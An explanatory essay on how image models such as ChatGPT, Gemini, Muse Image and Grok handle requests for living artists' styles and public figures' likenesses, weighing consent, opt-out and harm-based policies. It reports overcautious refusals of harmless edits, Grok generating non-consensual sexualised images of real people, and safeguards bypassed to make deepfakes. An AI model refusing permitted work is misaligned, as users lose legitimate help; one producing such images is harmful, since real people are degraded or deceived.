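# How Image Models Handle Requests for Living Artists' Styles and Images of Public Figures

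## How an image request is checked, and what the two rules cover

An image generator is an AI system that turns a written request, sometimes with an uploaded picture, into a new image. Most people use one through a chat assistant such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that people make more than 3 billion images a week with the company's image models. At that volume, a safeguard with an error rate of one in a thousand images would make about three million errors a week.

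Two kinds of request have caused developers particular trouble. A style request asks for an image that looks as if a named artist or studio had made it. The other kind asks for a picture of a real person, usually a public figure. A public figure is someone widely known to the public, though developers draw that line in different places. A recognisable depiction of a real person is called a likeness, whether or not the request named them. Developers often respond with a refusal, meaning the system returns no image. They have also tried changing the request, inspecting the finished image, and allowing the request with exceptions.

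### One request, step by step

A ChatGPT user might ask for a portrait of a named senator in the style of a named living painter. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's latest, describes the steps such a request goes through. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its risks, tests and safeguards. Other developers may order the steps differently.

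The request first goes to the chat model, the language model that conducts the conversation. Before anything reaches the image model, a prompt check judges the request, and the user gets a refusal if the request breaks policy. The check can be a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) or a language model, and OpenAI uses a language model in the 2.5 system. OpenAI's 2023 system also relied on blocklists, which are lists of names or words that trigger a refusal or a rewrite. A blocklist reacts to the painter's name wherever it appears, even in a request for a poster advertising the painter's own exhibition, while a language model can take the rest of the sentence into account.

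The user may get a picture even when the original wording breaks a rule. In prompt rewriting, a language model changes the request before generation starts, for instance by removing a name. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how ChatGPT rewrote requests for that image model, partly to add detail that would improve the picture and partly to remove public figures' names. In a test request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii, it replaced his name with "a political leader." A rewriter might keep the senator in the sample request but drop the painter, and the user would get a portrait in no particular artist's style. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a newer form, a "thinking" mode that reasons and can search the web before it generates an image. OpenAI trained this mode to turn requests that break policy into safe ones.

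A request that passes the first check goes to the image system, where OpenAI runs a second check with what it calls a safety reasoning model. This model takes in all the text and any uploaded picture. It needs both because a user may attach a photograph of the senator and type only an instruction about the background, in which case the text doesn't identify the person in the picture.

The model then generates the image. DALL·E 3 was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages until an image matching the text remains. Its 2025 successor, 4o image generation, is autoregressive, which means it builds the image piece by piece and predicts each piece from the earlier ones. Both kinds of model learn names from their training material. OpenAI trained DALL·E 3 on images paired with captions. When a painter's name recurs in captions, a model learns to link it with what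 those pictures share, such as a palette or a way of handling paint. It learns to link a senator's name to a face in the same way. Because the model also links those visual features to the other words in the captions, a request can produce the look or the face without using the name.

Image models sometimes draw, by accident, a public figure whom the user did not name. This happened occasionally in a trial of an early version of DALL·E 3, where OpenAI analysed more than 100,000 requests and found public figures in about 3,500 images. Users can also try to get such an image on purpose with a description-only request, which describes a person or character without giving the name. OpenAI responded by adding, among other things, a classifier that checked the finished images for public figures.

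That classifier was an output check, meaning a classifier or reasoning model that judges the finished image before the user sees it. In the 2.5 system, the safety reasoning model also does this, and the user doesn't see the image if the model flags a violation. An image that passes carries two marks of origin, C2PA metadata (an industry-standard record of where a file came from) and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. These marks help other people find out afterwards that an AI system produced the senator's portrait, but they don't prevent anyone from making it.

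Any of these checks can make two kinds of error. It can let forbidden images through, which lowers its recall (the share of forbidden images it catches), or it can refuse requests that the developer's own policy allows, which is called over-refusal. Developers have to trade one error against the other. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that letting the chat model refuse requests reduced violating images but increased over-refusal.

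These checks operate outside the image model and don't change what it is able to produce. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023, and again in 2025, that its model could imitate some artists when a prompt contained their names. Both times it responded by adding a refusal. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's checks.

### Two names, two kinds of complaint

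The senator and the painter have different grounds for objecting to the picture. The painter objects to how it looks. Someone who might have bought or commissioned a painting may now settle for an imitation obtained by using the painter's own name, even though a landscape in the painter's style shows no real person and makes no false claim about any event. Any harm is to the painter's livelihood, and it may build up over thousands of images, none of which looks objectionable by itself.

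The senator's case depends on who is in the picture, and an image can raise one complaint without raising the others. One complaint is that the senator never agreed to appear. Another is deception, which depends heavily on realism. A photorealistic picture of the senator at a meeting that never took place could mislead voters even if it is flattering. A third is about dignity, because a crude cartoon can be degrading even though it fools nobody, and labelling it as AI-made does not address that complaint. The law also treats a face and a manner of painting differently.

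Death affects the two rules differently as well. A living-artist rule is a developer's rule that the model declines style requests naming an artist who is alive, so it doesn't cover Picasso. OpenAI illustrated its 2023 discussion of artists' styles with a "Picasso-inspired cat". Limits on likenesses can still apply after the person dies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) reports that OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora, its video tool, after his estate complained.

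Developers still use the same tools for both rules, mostly because both kinds of request usually include a person's name in the text. Software can match the name against a list or delete it, and a language model can judge the sentence around it. A painter's name can fall under either rule, depending on whether the user asks for a portrait *of* the painter, which is a likeness, or a portrait *by* the painter, which is a style request.

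The safeguards for the two rules overlap only in part. For public figures, OpenAI's 2023 safeguards included refusals, a blocklist, rewriting of requests and an output classifier. For living artists, the company described a refusal and a blocklist, but no classifier that checks finished images for their styles. A reviewer can usually tell whether a particular person's face is in an image, but it is much harder to tell one painter's style from that of the painter's teachers or imitators. A living-artist rule therefore relies mainly on the wording of the request, while a developer can also enforce a likeness rule by checking the image itself.

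### OpenAI's rules from 2023 to 2026

When OpenAI released DALL·E 3 in October 2023, both halves of the sample request broke its rules. The company refused requests for the style of a named living artist, and it tried to prevent any images of public figures.

In March 2025, with 4o image generation, OpenAI began treating the two differently. It kept the living-artist rule, which it described as "a conservative approach" while it learned how artists and others used the model. For adult public figures, it switched to an opt-out policy, which allows depiction until the person objects. It still tried to block photorealistic images of public figures who are minors, along with images of anyone that broke its rules on violence, hateful imagery or erotic content. Under this policy, the system could draw the senator but had to refuse the painter's style. The news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI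 allowed studio styles while blocking artists' names, at a time when users were making images in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. ChatGPT sometimes refused those requests anyway.

The two 2026 system cards, for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April and Images 2.5 in September, are mainly about deception. In both, OpenAI says the new danger is greater realism, which without safeguards would allow more convincing deepfakes (fabricated images of real people and events). Neither card has a passage on artists' styles or the opt-out. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, also contain no rule on artists' styles. An outsider cannot tell from these documents whether the 2025 living-artist rule still applies.

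The consent rules are also more complicated than a simple opt-out. The usage policies forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", which seems to leave room for obvious caricature. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) are stricter about uploads: users may not use the image and video input features to reproduce anyone's likeness without express consent. So typing the senator's name and uploading the senator's photograph are subject to different conditions. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) had similarly required explicit consent for edits to pictures of real people, while offering public figures a form to opt out of generated ones. For video, MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) describes an opt-in policy for living people in Sora, but reports that users still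 made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also forbids impersonating anyone, living or dead, if the impersonation is undisclosed and meant to deceive. Adults can complain to Google if another user has generated or altered their likeness in the Gemini app without their explicit consent.

### Three views of what developers should do

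One view is that the system should refuse unless the named artist or the person depicted has agreed. OpenAI came close to this view in the King case. In the statement Bloomberg quoted, the company gave public figures and their families the final say over the figures' likenesses, though it also conceded that depicting historical figures serves strong free speech interests.

A second view is that image models should depict named people by default and block the particular images that do harm. Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, defended the company's move in this direction in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She did not want OpenAI deciding which people were "important enough" for special treatment, and preferred an opt-out list open to anyone the model could depict. She also argued that developers give too much weight to hypothetical worst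 cases and too little to the jokes and ideas that a refusal prevents.

According to the third view, developers should leave restrictions on style and likeness to legislators and courts, and not add prohibitions of their own.

People who hold these views disagree about values, but their positions also depend on different facts. A policy of refusal needs checks that catch most forbidden images without blocking many permitted ones. A policy of permission depends even more on the output check, which has to distinguish satire from fraud in a finished picture. Evidence from deployed systems is relevant to both policies. Rewriting requests might spare users some refusals, if the resulting images are still useful. A developer who wants to train a model to follow a rule about "the style of a living artist", or about real people, has to state the rule precisely enough for the model to learn it. A refusal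 by one company may achieve little if the user can take the same request to another tool.

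## The case for refusing unless the named person agrees

The people named in these requests, and the organisations that represent them, hold this view most firmly. In July 2026, Creative Artists Agency (CAA), a Hollywood talent agency, said nobody should use a person's name, likeness, voice or creative work "without clear, documented consent" (Ray, 2026, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*). That standard covers both the painter and the senator in the sample request, so a developer who followed it would refuse unless both had explicitly agreed.

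### From the name to the harm

The argument for requiring consent is that a living artist's name gives users a shortcut to a look that may have taken decades to develop, and that they include it because they don't want a generic picture. OpenAI illustrated what a name adds by comparing its Picasso-inspired cat with one made from the same request without the painter's name. The Graphic Artists Guild, an American association, warns that requests naming living artists produce works that seem to come from a recognisable artist, which people can then license without commissioning that artist. Similarly, SAG-AFTRA, the union for American screen actors and other media professionals, calls voice and likeness the two most necessary tools its members have for making a living.

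The next step in the argument is that the harm falls on the named person. Besides losing commissions, an illustrator may seem to endorse whatever the picture promotes. Illustration Québec (2026), an association of illustrators, objects that users attach artists' styles to products and causes the artists never approved, which can damage their reputations. It considers this a violation of moral rights, which are authors' rights to be credited for their work and to protect its integrity. In *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz* (2023), the illustrator told a US Senate subcommittee that AI companies' practices were a "dire threat" to many American jobs, including her own.

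Much of Ortiz's complaint, though, is about training. *Artists should receive retrospective payments for works used to train AI* (Ware, 2025) describes a joint statement on the same issue by organisations representing more than 100,000 visual artists. The organisations want an end to unauthorised copying of artists' works from the web and payment for past use. A living-artist rule provides neither, because it only restricts imitation by name, and a model that refuses requests naming a painter was still trained on the paintings. The rule also doesn't help an illustrator whose client is happy with a generic AI picture.

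Some performers already have arrangements that require asking first. SAG-AFTRA's *Instagram Live Q & A on AI* explains the union's contract terms for digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or appearance. The producer must give a "reasonably specific description" of each intended use, and the performer signs or initials the consent separately, so the producer can't hide it in the standard terms. Under an agreement between SAG-AFTRA and Narrativ, a platform for voice replicas in advertising, the performer sees the draft advertisement before accepting or declining and sets the price, above a union minimum. The singer FKA twigs told senators that she had made a deepfake of herself that speaks many languages in her own tone of voice, and that she controlled its use, according to Pollstar's *FKA Twigs Testifies As Congress Makes Early Moves On AI Abuse Protection*.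 These arrangements all involve an identified performer, and usually a buyer with a budget. They are decent evidence that people will negotiate over a replica, but nobody has run such a process for billions of casual image requests.

The last step in the argument is that people can complain only after the picture exists, when others may already have copied it. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's national executive director, said that rightsholders could not feasibly find every use of their material (MPR News, *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent*, 2025). An opt-out has a related weakness, because it protects only people who know they need it. In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2023), Universal Music's counsel agreed that AI-made content should be labeled, but argued that disclosure does not make up for using an artist's name or likeness without permission.

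### OpenAI's two attempts

DALL·E 3 was stricter than CAA's demand, because OpenAI described no way for an artist or a public figure to give permission. ChatGPT refused requests for a living artist's style even if the artist would not have minded. OpenAI attributed this rule to concern in the creative community. For public figures, it cited misinformation and "ethical questions around consent and misrepresentation."

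The rule on public figures mostly held in OpenAI's own tests. The company ran 500 machine-written requests for public figures through the launch version, and none of the images showed one. It then tried 500 requests from the earlier trial that it knew were likely to produce public figures, and about 0.7% of them still did. OpenAI published no comparable number for artists' styles.

Two years later, OpenAI gave people a way to consent to the use of their likeness. Its video app Sora, launched on 30 September 2025, let them record their face and voice as a "cameo" that could be put into new scenes. *Launching Sora responsibly* (OpenAI, 2025) says that only the owner of a cameo decided who could use it, and that the owner could withdraw access at any time. Owners could also see and delete any video that included them, even another user's unpublished draft. Sora was supposed to block videos of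 public figures who had not set up a cameo.

Some public figures were glad to take part. *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) recounts that the boxer and influencer Jake Paul gave permission, and users showed him causing a scene on an aeroplane. Paul reportedly shared one of the fakes. DALL·E 3's rule would have prevented these fakes even though Paul had no objection.

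Early evidence on enforcement was mixed. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, tested six generators and found that Sora made a video of a public figure only when the request tagged that person's cameo. But Reality Defender, a company that detects AI-made media, had created deepfakes on Sora within a day of its release, according to the same article. OpenAI had been tightening the restrictions shortly before the article appeared. The cameo rule seems to have stopped ordinary requests by then, but it did not stop skilled attempts at launch.

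The videos of Bryan Cranston came from that first, invite-only period. He took the matter to his union, SAG-AFTRA, and in October 2025 they issued a joint statement with OpenAI and the agencies. OpenAI apologised and agreed to work with them on stronger safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. It also promised to respond "expeditiously" to later complaints, MacRumors reported. The dispute was over OpenAI's failure to enforce the opt-in rule for performers' likenesses, which had been in place from the start and which both sides already accepted.

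Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that CAA and United Talent Agency had opted their clients out of Sora 2 earlier in the month, before that agreement, and that United Talent called the app "exploitation, not innovation." Some of Hollywood's anger was about a separate rule, which let Sora use copyrighted material unless the owner opted out. SAG-AFTRA's leaders told members that this rule "threatens the economic foundation of our entire industry," according to TheWrap.

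The rule for living people did not cover the dead, who can't record a cameo. Users made videos in which Martin Luther King Jr. changed his "I Have a Dream" speech and the late children's television presenter Fred Rogers welcomed the rapper Tupac Shakur to his neighbourhood. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, begged people to stop sending her videos of her father. MPR News quotes her as writing that people were making "disgusting, over-processed hotdogs out of the lives of human beings." After the complaint from King's estate, OpenAI let the representatives of other dead figures ask for a block too. Living people therefore had to opt in before their likeness could be used, while a dead person's likeness could be used unless a representative opted out. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article published by the University of Miami Law Review, observes that OpenAI went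 on allowing depictions of celebrities who were no longer alive.

The consent argument is harder to apply to dead people. A dead actor loses no work and can't be asked, so the case has to rest on the family's distress or the estate's property rights. Bernice King, a lawyer and Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter, relied partly on property rights, noting that many states let heirs control a dead person's likeness, in some cases for up to 100 years. Developers can ask those heirs for permission, but this doesn't protect a dead person whose heirs are unknown or uninterested.

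OpenAI later accepted weaker proof of consent for living people as well. By March 2026 it had renamed cameos "characters", and OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes a second way to show consent. A user could upload a photograph of family or friends and turn it into a video after attesting that the people in it had agreed. Those people no longer had to do anything in the app. To compensate, OpenAI set stricter limits on what such videos could show.

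OpenAI published those rules on 23 March and announced the next day that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power and a turn towards business products. The app shut on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the date outside developers would lose access. In October, Yang's (2026) Chinese-language summary of The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was in talks to hand the model to a film-technology start-up. None of this counts for or against the consent rule, since OpenAI closed the app for unrelated reasons. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, reports that some civil-society groups objected that the closure offered no redress for harm already done.

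### Meta's Muse Image

Meta tried the opposite default when it released its new image model, Muse Image, on 7 July 2026. The model let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a generated picture, and Meta switched this feature on for every adult with a public account. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) explained that people who objected had to find the setting and turn it off, and that nobody received a notice when someone else made an image of them. People therefore had no practical way to find these images. According to Android Authority, turning the setting off also did not remove images that other users had already made. Crabtree-Ireland had warned of something close to this the year before.

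CAA complained the day after the launch, asking Meta to "make protection the default on Muse Image, not the exception," in a statement quoted by Tubefilter (2026). On 9 July SAG-AFTRA urged all Instagram users, not only its members, to opt out. The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026) reported that the union called anything less than a "clear and conspicuous opt-in" unacceptable. Outside Hollywood, Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026) reported that Allegra Spender, an Australian member of parliament, had opted out and spoken against it.

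Meta answered at first that its tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. That reasonably addresses the fear of harmful pictures, but CAA and SAG-AFTRA were objecting that Meta had offered people's faces to strangers without asking, even if the resulting images were harmless.

On 10 July Meta gave way and removed the tagging of Instagram accounts from Muse Image. In a notice added to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the company wrote that the feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available. SAG-AFTRA called the withdrawal "the responsible thing to do." Muse Image itself remained available, though some coverage, including Stan (2026), in *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash*, could leave the impression that Meta had withdrawn the whole model. The notice included no consent rule for public figures whom a user only names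 in a request.

The reversal is good evidence that an opt-out can be politically untenable when the material is people's own photographs and they learn of it from the news. It is weaker evidence for refusing to draw the senator, because a model has learned the senator's face from years of public pictures and voters have reasons to depict the senator.

### Satire, fame and proof of identity

A strict consent rule would let politicians flatter themselves with AI tools and stop critics from using the same tools to mock them. CJR reports that in the autumn of 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted AI videos of the vice-president, JD Vance, as an oafish cartoon, and President Trump mocked Democratic leaders with an AI video. The rule would have blocked these videos, because their targets would almost certainly not have agreed to them. It would have allowed an advertisement by Andrew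 Cuomo, then running for mayor of New York, that used AI to show him driving a subway train and washing the windows of a tall building.

Bernice King answered the free speech argument by pointing out that her father was not an elected official and that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech. They were foolishness." Her answer leaves room for a rule that gives people who hold office a weaker claim to refuse consent. Supporters of a consent requirement can also argue that an image model's refusal silences nobody, since a cartoonist can still draw a senator by hand. That argument is less persuasive for people who can't draw, and they are much of the reason these tools are popular. An exception for officeholders would allow a good deal of political satire, but the developer would have to decide whether it also covers candidates and politically active billionaires. OpenAI's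 statement with the King estate contained no such exception.

Critics also say that a consent rule protects famous people better than obscure ones. Cranston had a union and an agency to take up his case, and he received an apology within weeks. Supporters reply that this is a better argument against opt-outs, which favor people with staff to watch for new products and fill in forms, while an opt-in protects even someone who has never heard of the app. CAA's statement begins with "no one", and SAG-AFTRA addressed every Instagram user, so neither limited its position to famous people.

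The reply seems right about the rule itself, but enforcing the rule is harder. An illustrator with a small following may not be on any blocklist, even if the model has learned enough from their pictures to imitate them. An output check can recognise only faces it has some way to identify. Private individuals are safer from typed requests, because a model usually hasn't learned what they look like, but anyone with a photograph of them can upload it. The developer then has to find out whether the person in the photograph agreed.

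A developer who accepts permission needs a record of who gave it and some assurance of that person's identity. Otherwise an impostor could approve images of the senator. Sora's cameos were a registry of this kind for faces and voices, though only inside one company's app. Painters have no equivalent for their styles, because a style can't be captured by looking into a camera, and two painters may share a name.

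Supporters can answer that developers need to verify only permission, not refusal. A developer with no registry can refuse all requests that name a living artist or public figure, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 3, and add permissions as it becomes able to verify them. But this also blocks some of the people the rule is meant to protect, such as a painter who wants a poster in her own style and cannot prove that the style is hers.

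## The case for allowing named people by default and blocking harmful images

A history teacher might want a cartoon of a senator arguing with Abraham Lincoln, and a swindler might want a photograph of the same senator endorsing a fake investment. A system that blocks the senator's name would refuse both requests. People who favour allowing named people by default think the developer should judge the requested picture instead, so that the system draws the cartoon and refuses the photograph.

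Joanne Jang defended this position most fully in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, which she wrote the week OpenAI released 4o image generation. She said OpenAI was giving up "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" and would try to block only what could hurt people outside the chat.

### Jang's reasons

Jang thought employees of AI companies should not be "the arbiters" of what people may create, partly because they can't foresee what people will want. After each launch, she wrote, OpenAI's staff discovered uses they had never imagined, including some that looked obvious in hindsight. A broad ban written before launch would block those uses along with the dangerous ones. The software developer Willison (2025) singled out this point as the one that resonated with him.

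Staff can also mistake their own discomfort for harm. Without clear guidelines, OpenAI's model had refused requests to make a person look heavier or to make someone's eyes look more Asian. The refusals unintentionally implied that being heavy or looking Asian was offensive. Jang's team therefore asked whether a request could hurt someone in the real world or merely offended the people writing the rules.

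Her other main argument was that refusals cause losses nobody records. She and her colleagues often caught themselves asking whether people really needed better memes when the same memes could offend someone. Jang came to think the question was unfair, because it requires people to justify small everyday pleasures against a hypothetical worst case. She mentioned the phrase "invisible graveyards", which critics of drug regulators use for patients who die waiting for a treatment to be approved. She found it too morbid for pictures, but the same reasoning applies. The victim of a faked photograph can complain and a reporter can write about it, but a teacher whose request for a cartoon is refused just gives up on it. A developer who learns mainly from complaints will therefore tend to refuse too many requests.

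These arguments justify permission only if the developer can pick out the dangerous images. Jang credited "more precise technical levers" with making the looser policy possible. Her example was the swastika, which OpenAI chose not to ban outright because it also appears in educational material. The company was still working on ways to recognise harmful uses of it, so she was partly relying on unfinished tools.

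The argument about arbiters is weaker than it first seems, because someone at OpenAI still has to decide which images count as harmful and define "harmful" well enough to train a model on it. The staff do give up the power to rule on whether a person is important or a joke is in good taste. That helps less when the alleged harm is to someone's reputation, since people disagree about which jokes damage a reputation. Jang also made an exception to the principle for under-18s, writing that OpenAI "decided to play it safe."

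The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggested commercial and political motives. OpenAI was competing with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose Grok 3 placed almost no restrictions on images, and AI companies were under political pressure in the United States to be "less woke." Both may well have influenced the policy. That doesn't make Jang's reasons wrong, but a policy that a company adopts under pressure may not last once the pressure changes.

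### What OpenAI changed in March 2025

The 4o image model could often draw a public figure from a typed request alone. OpenAI had tried to suppress that ability altogether in DALL·E 3. In the 4o addendum, it announced that it would leave the ability in place for adult public figures and apply the safeguards it already used for edits to uploaded realistic photographs of people. Those safeguards depend on what the edited picture would show, so the system no longer had to refuse a request just because it named a public figure.

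OpenAI kept several limits. It tried to block erotic images, with extra safeguards against sexual deepfakes. It generally allowed violence in artistic or fictional scenes but tried to prevent graphic, photorealistic violence in certain contexts. Users could include hateful symbols in a critical, educational or neutral setting, but not in extremist propaganda. These rules would probably allow a cartoon of the senator losing a sword fight but not a realistic picture of the senator's bloodied body.

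OpenAI was stricter about children. It tried to block photorealistic images of public figures who are minors, and at launch it did not let users edit realistic photographs of any child. A classifier enforced the rule on edits by sorting each uploaded picture into one of three groups: no realistic person, a realistic adult, or a realistic child. Pictures with both an adult and a child went into the child group, and OpenAI tuned the classifier to put doubtful cases there too. OpenAI accepted that this would stop some young-looking adults from editing their own photographs.

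In return, OpenAI expected benefits for educational, historical, satirical and political speech. It gave no examples or measurements, so the size of the benefit is a matter of judgement. Its current usage policies also limit the benefit to political speech by forbidding the use of its services for political campaigning or lobbying, so a rival's campaign may not generate a picture mocking the senator, although a voter may.

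Jang's post did not discuss artists' styles, and OpenAI kept its living-artist rule, so none of this applied to the painter. Her reasoning is hard to apply to styles, because an output check can look for nudity or gore, but a landscape in the painter's style contains nothing of that kind. An opt-out list for artists would be easier to run, since the system could check names in requests against it, but OpenAI did not describe one.

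### How the opt-out works

Jang wrote that the opt-out was for anyone the models could depict, but the addendum and OpenAI's July 2025 guidance on making images offered it only to public figures. The guidance linked to an opt-out form but did not explain how OpenAI would confirm that the person filling it in was the senator or someone acting for the senator. It also did not specify whether an opt-out blocks the name, the face or both. Blocking only the name would not stop requests that describe the person without naming them or that use an uploaded photograph.

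When the policy came out, Willison wondered whether there would be "a stampede of public figures" opting out. OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether this happened. Its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists about 1.6 million requests for access to personal data in 2024, about 750,000 for deletion and 77,000 for correction. The report has no category for requests not to be depicted, and the opt-out began after 2024.

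The other evidence is limited and mixed. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2025), described a flood of images of public figures within weeks of the launch and said Australian politicians had either decided against opting out or didn't know they could. Either is plausible, since some politicians are happy for people to draw them. Hollywood agencies, by contrast, opted clients out of Sora, and TheWrap's *Protecting Your Likeness From AI* advised other entertainers to ask the agencies or the studios for help.

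The opt-out also conflicts with the argument for allowing satire. If the senator opts out, that blocks the teacher's cartoon as well as the swindler's photograph, and the politicians who most deserve satire may be the most likely to opt out. When someone asks OpenAI to keep personal data out of ChatGPT's written answers, the company weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest, case by case. It has not described doing the same for images. Reviewing image opt-outs this way would protect satire of officeholders, but OpenAI's staff would then have to decide who is important enough to be open to mockery, which is close to the decision Jang wanted to take away from them.

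### Google's rules

Google moved in the same direction about six months after OpenAI. According to CJR, the Gemini chatbot had been among the most restrictive systems the Tow Center tested. After an image release in October 2025, however, it made realistic pictures of Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Elon Musk, Taylor Swift and Andrew Cuomo. CJR inferred from this that Google had changed its policy.

The current rules fit that inference. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* list kinds of harmful output, such as gore, harassment and sexually explicit material, and contain no rule on public figures. Google says it also considers context, including educational, documentary and artistic uses. The guideline on false information may not cover a fake photograph of the senator at a meeting, because it applies only to inaccuracies that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances.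 Google would then have to rely on its separate ban on deceptive impersonation, which is addressed to users.

Outside developers who build on Google's models face an additional filter. According to Google Cloud's documentation, it checks both requests and finished images for photorealistic depictions of celebrities that violate Google's safety policies. The wording implies that some of these depictions don't violate the policies, without indicating which.

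To use Google's complaint procedure for likenesses, a person signs in with a personal account, takes a selfie to verify their identity, and uploads one image or video. Google's software then checks that a Google tool made it. If the complaint succeeds, Google may restrict the account of the user responsible, but the procedure doesn't remove the picture from the web. Google's identity check is much clearer than anything OpenAI has described for its form. But the senator can use the procedure only after finding a picture, and a successful complaint doesn't stop other users from making more.

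### xAI and the missing half of the policy

In 2025, Grok went well beyond Jang's position by allowing images of named people with little blocking of harmful ones. It refused no requests for the fifteen public figures in the Tow Center's test, although it drew one of them, the New York mayoral candidate Zohran Mamdani, inaccurately. CJR reported that users could make nearly any image they wanted, including sexually explicit ones.

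Around the turn of the year, researchers found Grok producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour, and people were using it on pictures of real women and children (Nolan, 2026). On 9 January xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make such images but didn't change what subscribers could make. Five days later the company announced that it had blocked all users from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The block seems to have helped. Months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* relayed researchers' view that the new filters had reduced "undressing" images of real people, though sexualised deepfakes of famous women were still on the service.

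On paper, xAI's position is now much closer to Jang's. Its policy, published under the name SpaceXSI and in force since 14 August, does not forbid depicting real people or require their consent (SpaceXSI, 2026). It forbids undressing them, showing them in pornography, impersonating them deceptively, defaming them, or portraying them in a "false light", an American legal term for a misleading and offensive portrayal. Read literally, the false-light rule covers some faked photographs that contain no nudity or violence. The policy includes no opt-out, but people can report intimate images of themselves without an account.

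Critics of permissive rules often point to Grok, which did cause severe harm. But xAI had not put effective blocks in place, so Grok is poor evidence against a policy of allowing named people while blocking sexual images. It is better evidence that the blocks should be in place before a model is allowed to depict real people. At thousands of images an hour, a developer that adds them only after complaints will already have harmed many people.

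### Who should have to act

The most common objection to an opt-out is that it makes the wrong person do the work. A senator who never asked OpenAI to learn their face has to fill in a form, then start again with the next company. It is also unclear who qualifies. When OpenAI promised in October 2025 to let representatives of historical figures object, Fortune (2025) noted that the company had not clearly explained how it would distinguish historical figures from public figures.

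Defenders of the opt-out can reply that the burden is small and that most of the people who bear it can manage it. A model can draw someone from a typed name only if it has seen many pictures of them, and most such people are famous enough to have staff. No one needs to opt out of the worst images, because the developer is supposed to block those for everybody. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Generative AI companies face allegations of prioritising profits over effective rightsholder-oriented guardrails* describes a woman who received AI-generated images of herself hanging from a noose. A rule against threatening and violent images would cover her case whether or not she was well known or had opted out.

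This argument seems persuasive for the senator, who sought public office and has staff to handle the paperwork. It is weaker for an actor whose face is part of what she sells, and weaker still for people who are only partly public, such as a local journalist or a crime victim whose picture was in the newspapers for a month. A model may have learned their faces, and they have no agent watching for new products. A developer could reduce the problem by telling people how to opt out and what an opt-out blocks, while still allowing named people by default.

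### Pictures that look harmless in the chat

The other serious objection is that checking an image can't reveal how it will be used. Suppose a user asks for a realistic photograph of the senator shaking hands with a building contractor. The picture contains nothing sexual, hateful or violent, but it could damage the senator's career if someone posted it with a caption about a bribe. BGR's *Google's Nano Banana Is Highlighting A Big Problem With AI Image Generation* makes this point about Google's tool, which can show a user on a red carpet they never walked and can just as easily show somebody else in a place they never visited.

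A developer may let through even deceptive requests that are easier to spot. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, tested Google's Nano Banana Pro for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. They asked for images to support 30 false claims about politicians, public health and well-known brands, and the model produced images for all 30. The test was small and covered one model two weeks after its release, but a system that misses false claims from a known list is unlikely to catch the handshake.

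OpenAI has responded partly by widening what counts as harmful. Its tests of Images 2.5 included "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" among the content its safeguards should stop, and it says it now evaluates images by the harm they are likely to cause in use. These rules could cover the handshake, but OpenAI still has to infer the user's purpose from a request that may not reveal it.

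The company also relies on marks of origin, but many people who see the handshake on social media will never check for them. A Reality Defender spokesperson told CJR that such marks are often not enough to confirm whether someone has manipulated an image, and OpenAI concedes that there is "no single solution" to tracing where images come from.

A more promising reply is that the need for permission should depend on how realistic the output is. OpenAI already reasons this way about video. When CJR asked why Sora was so much stricter than ChatGPT, the company said that "hyperrealistic video and audio" raise concerns about likeness, misuse and deception. But OpenAI acknowledged in its system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 that still images have become more realistic too. If realism justifies requiring permission for video, it is hard to see why a photorealistic still of the senator should need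 none.

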